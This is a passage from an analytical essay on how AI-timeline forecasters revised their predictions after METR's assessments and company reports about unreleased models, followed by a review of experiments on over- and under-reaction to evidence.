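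The panel also forecast the longest task, as measured by METR, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and both experts and superforecasters expected about 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the forecast for December. That result counted even though Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available, whereas the question about AGI would have excluded the model.

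### The revisions of November 2026

Evidence about unreleased systems had its largest recorded effect on forecasts after METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They used the term for the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

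In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the biggest of the forecasters' many reasons for the change.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence the company had removed from the report could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One sceptic replied that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admitted readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

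thezvi's objection, that people with inside information had already been reporting fast progress, applies to these revisions too. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, whereas Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. On this view, METR's main contribution was to make people believe what the companies had already told them. A forecaster who had doubted the companies could still reasonably have made a large update, because METR was a more independent source.

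Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires a loop in which better AI does more research, that research speeds up progress even with fixed computing power, and faster progress produces better AI. METR's findings raised Davidson's estimate of how much more research better AI can do. They also showed that research could speed up about twofold before a shortage of computing power held it back, but not whether the shortage would hold it back later.

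The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind on 13 November. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's evidence about hidden systems came partly from companies' reports about their own work. OpenAI reported that the researchers who used AI coding agents most had gone from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Patel also cited METR's report and the recent proofs in mathematics. Outsiders can check the proofs, but have to take the companies' word for the usage figures. Even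 a correct proof does not settle Patel's main inference that AI will be as good at AI research as it is at well-defined mathematical problems.

Patel had mostly changed his mind before METR's report, so the report can't have caused the whole change. In mid-October, he told an interviewer that systems matching people in all mental work were a couple of years away. He also described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that the employee claimed to have inside information but refused to say whether it was a new model or a test result. A forecaster can give the employee's prediction some weight as a sincere opinion, but can't tell whether it rests on the same evidence as other staff members' predictions.

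Other people saw the same news and kept much later dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a 27 November debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, producing AI better than any human expert, at more than 50%. Erdil put it at about 20% and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Data from inside AI companies can also support later dates, as in Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google.

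| Forecaster | Date | Revision | Role of unreleased systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Automated AI research by the start of 2029: 25% to 15% | None among the stated reasons |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Small, through the views of company staff |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Moderate, through staff surveys about Mythos Preview |
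| Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2030 to 2027 | Large, through METR's report |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence: most of a decade away to 2030 or sooner | Large, through proofs and company data |

In a collection of public forecasts, almost everyone moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. This looks like herding, but the forecasters could also all have been reacting sensibly to the same few models. It would be more worrying if each person kept moving in the same direction for years, because they could then have predicted their own next change.

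### Experiments on belief revision

We can't tell from these records whether a forecaster updated by the right amount, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for an announcement. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem by running experiments in which they set the ratio themselves.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told people that a card came from one of two decks with different, known mixes of suits, then showed them the card's suit and asked them to estimate how likely it was to have come from each deck. People generally moved their estimates too far when the card should have moved them from 50% to less than about 64%, and didn't move them far enough when the evidence was stronger. The economists found the same pattern in sports betting and financial markets.

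They measured the strength of evidence by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and the curve that fitted people's answers was roughly:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio that people act on |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 17 |

In the running example, the lab's announcement that its hidden system did T had a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone following this curve would treat it as about 5 and raise the probability that the system can do T from 26% to 65% instead of 78%. The errors with weak evidence are smaller but can add up. Ten independent headlines with a ratio of 1.1 each should raise the probability of the fast world from 40% to 63%. Someone who treated each ratio as 1.16 would end at 74%.

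Both errors seem possible in AI forecasting, where people read vague announcements every week but see a computer-checked proof or a long independent investigation much less often. But the experiments only partly apply to it, because participants knew the mix of cards in each deck and had no reason to think the experimenter was misleading them. A forecaster who raises T only to 65% may be underreacting, or may trust the lab less than the example assumes.

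Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, found that people attend too much to how extreme evidence is and too little to how much of it there is. They told students that a coin, when spun, favoured one side by three to two, and asked how likely it was to favour heads. The correct answer is 88% after either five heads in five spins or 19 heads in 33 spins, because heads lead by five in both cases. The students' median answers were 92.5% after the five spins and 60% after the 33.

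A famous theorem from an unreleased model is like the five spins, an extreme result from a tiny sample. A small difference between two models over thousands of trials is more like the 33 spins. The experiment suggests that readers will overrate the theorem relative to the trials, especially if the developer doesn't disclose the number of attempts. However, the analogy fails when a weaker system would almost never have succeeded, because a single success is then strong evidence, and a reader who has learned to distrust small samples could easily underrate it.

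In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasters updated, using more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less accurate ones tended to keep their first answer or make rare, large changes. In a randomised part of the tournament, training in probability made people more accurate, and smaller updates accounted for part of the improvement.

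Forecasters who made small updates did better mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, so their results don't show that making smaller updates is enough to make a forecaster accurate. The questions also usually had answers within months, so participants could learn from their mistakes, while someone forecasting AI for 2034 may have to wait eight years.

Evidence can also arrive all at once. METR published its conclusions on a single day, and a forecaster who trusted them should have updated fully then instead of over several months. But much related evidence had appeared earlier, including Anthropic's own estimate of a 1.5-fold speed-up. A forecaster who had given the company's claims even partial weight in September would have had less to revise in November.
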